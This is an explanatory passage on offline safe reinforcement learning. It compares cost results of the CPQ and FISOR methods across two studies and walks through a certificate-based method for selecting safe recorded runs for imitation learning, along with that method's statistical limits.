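A low cost alone can be misleading here too. In Keswani and colleagues' tests, an older method called CPQ, which treats unfamiliar actions as dangerous, had no violations in a task that involved making a four-legged robot run, but it earned less reward than the worst recorded run. In all nine driving tasks, CPQ stayed within the cost limit but also earned less reward than any recorded run.

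The results are also less stable than the tables suggest. Chemingui and colleagues and Keswani and colleagues both tested CPQ and FISOR, a method that aims for zero violations, with the same limit on some of the same tasks. These are some of the average costs, as multiples of the limit:

| Method and task | Chemingui and colleagues | Keswani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| FISOR, Ball Run | 1.28 | 0.00 |
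| FISOR, Drone Run | 2.52 | 0.55 |
| CPQ, Car Run | 0.20 | 10.49 |
| CPQ, Car Circle | 0.00 | 4.48 |

In every row, the method is safe in one study and unsafe in the other. The reason isn't clear, but both studies trained each method only three times per task and tested each policy in 20 runs. Even a policy with no violations in 20 independent runs could have a violation rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. These experiments can identify promising designs, but they can't show that a policy is safe enough for a system that must not fail.

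### A certificate for the recordings

The methods that learn from costs need a cost for every recorded step, which somebody has to define. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, ask for much less. A person looks at pairs of short clips and says which is safer, and also judges for 200 complete runs whether their cost exceeded the budget. The method then works as follows:

1. A neural network learns from the comparisons to give each state a safety value.
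2. The program averages these values over each recorded run and ranks the runs.
3. It uses the 200 judgments to decide how far down the ranking it can go before too many unsafe runs get in.
4. A policy learns to imitate the selected runs.

The third step provides the certificate. In the main experiments, at most 25% of the selected runs may be unsafe (α), and the permitted chance of wrongly certifying a selection is 10% (δ). The program starts with the top 15% of the ranking, which contains about 30 of the 200 judged runs. If more than a quarter of this selection were unsafe, the chance of finding at most four unsafe runs among the 30 would be just under 10%. The selection therefore passes if at most four of the 30 are unsafe.

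The program then tests larger and larger selections until one fails, and keeps the last one that passed. Running many tests doesn't raise the chance of a wrong certificate above 10%. The certificate can be wrong only if the first selection that is too unsafe passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 10%.

This limits the chance that the program issues a certificate *and* the certificate is wrong. Somebody who already has a certificate faces a different risk. Haroon and Fleming repeated the third step 2,000 times for each trained ranking, with different samples of judged runs:

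| Task | Program issues a certificate | Wrong certificates among those issued |
|---|---|---|
| Point Goal 1 | 65% | 7% |
| Half Cheetah | 24% | 20% |
| Point Goal 2 | 5% | 100% |

In Point Goal 2, even the best selection contains too many unsafe runs, so any certificate issued there is a mistake. Haroon and Fleming therefore recommend estimating how often the program would issue a certificate, and trusting a certificate less if the program would rarely issue one.

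They select whole runs because selecting individual safe steps can lose what made a run safe. Suppose 20% of drivers always act safely, and the others act safely at 70% of steps. Then 76% of the recorded actions at any step are safe, and a policy that imitates these frequencies gets through ten steps safely only 6% of the time ($0.76^{10}$). Weighting each safe action 20 times as heavily as a risky one still gives only a 21% chance of 100 safe steps in a row. In this example, a policy that imitates only the runs with no risky actions is always safe.

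The finished policies kept their average cost within budget on 12 of 15 DSRL tasks. Only four of these had a certificate. For the others, the program fell back on a cautious selection, which it labeled uncertified. With the limit on unsafe runs set at 5% instead of 25%, it issued no certificates.

Haroon and Fleming state that they certify the training set, not the policy. In the Swimmer task, only 14.5% of the selected runs were unsafe, below the 25% limit, although the program could not certify this. The policy's average cost was nevertheless 58.9, against a budget of 20. Selecting more runs from the same ranking lowered it to about 15, so the first policy probably had too few runs to learn from.

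Even when Haroon and Fleming trained policies only on runs that were truly within the budget, the policies exceeded it on three of the 15 tasks. Some runs are only just within the budget, so small copying errors can take the policy over it. Larger errors can lead the policy into states that none of the selected runs contain.

The certificate is still useful for preparing data. CDT, a program that learns from costs, exceeded the budget on both certified navigation tasks when trained on all the recordings. Haroon and Fleming retrained it on certified selections for all four certified tasks, and it stayed within the budget in all 36 training runs.

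Selecting only safe runs can also remove the runs that accomplish the task. In another set of tasks, a drone had to fly fast without breaking its limits. Imitating all the recorded runs earned a reward of 383 but exceeded the cost budget. Imitating only the selected runs reduced the cost to zero, but the reward fell to 42. Haroon and Fleming say their method cannot detect such a drop in reward.

They also measured the finished policies directly. Across the 15 main tasks, they estimated a 22.4% chance that a run exceeds its budget, compared with 62.7% for policies that imitate all the recordings. The three tasks with excessive average costs may account for much of the 22.4%. This measurement gives more information about the policies than a certificate for the training data can, but it required letting the policies fail, which did no harm because the robots were simulated.
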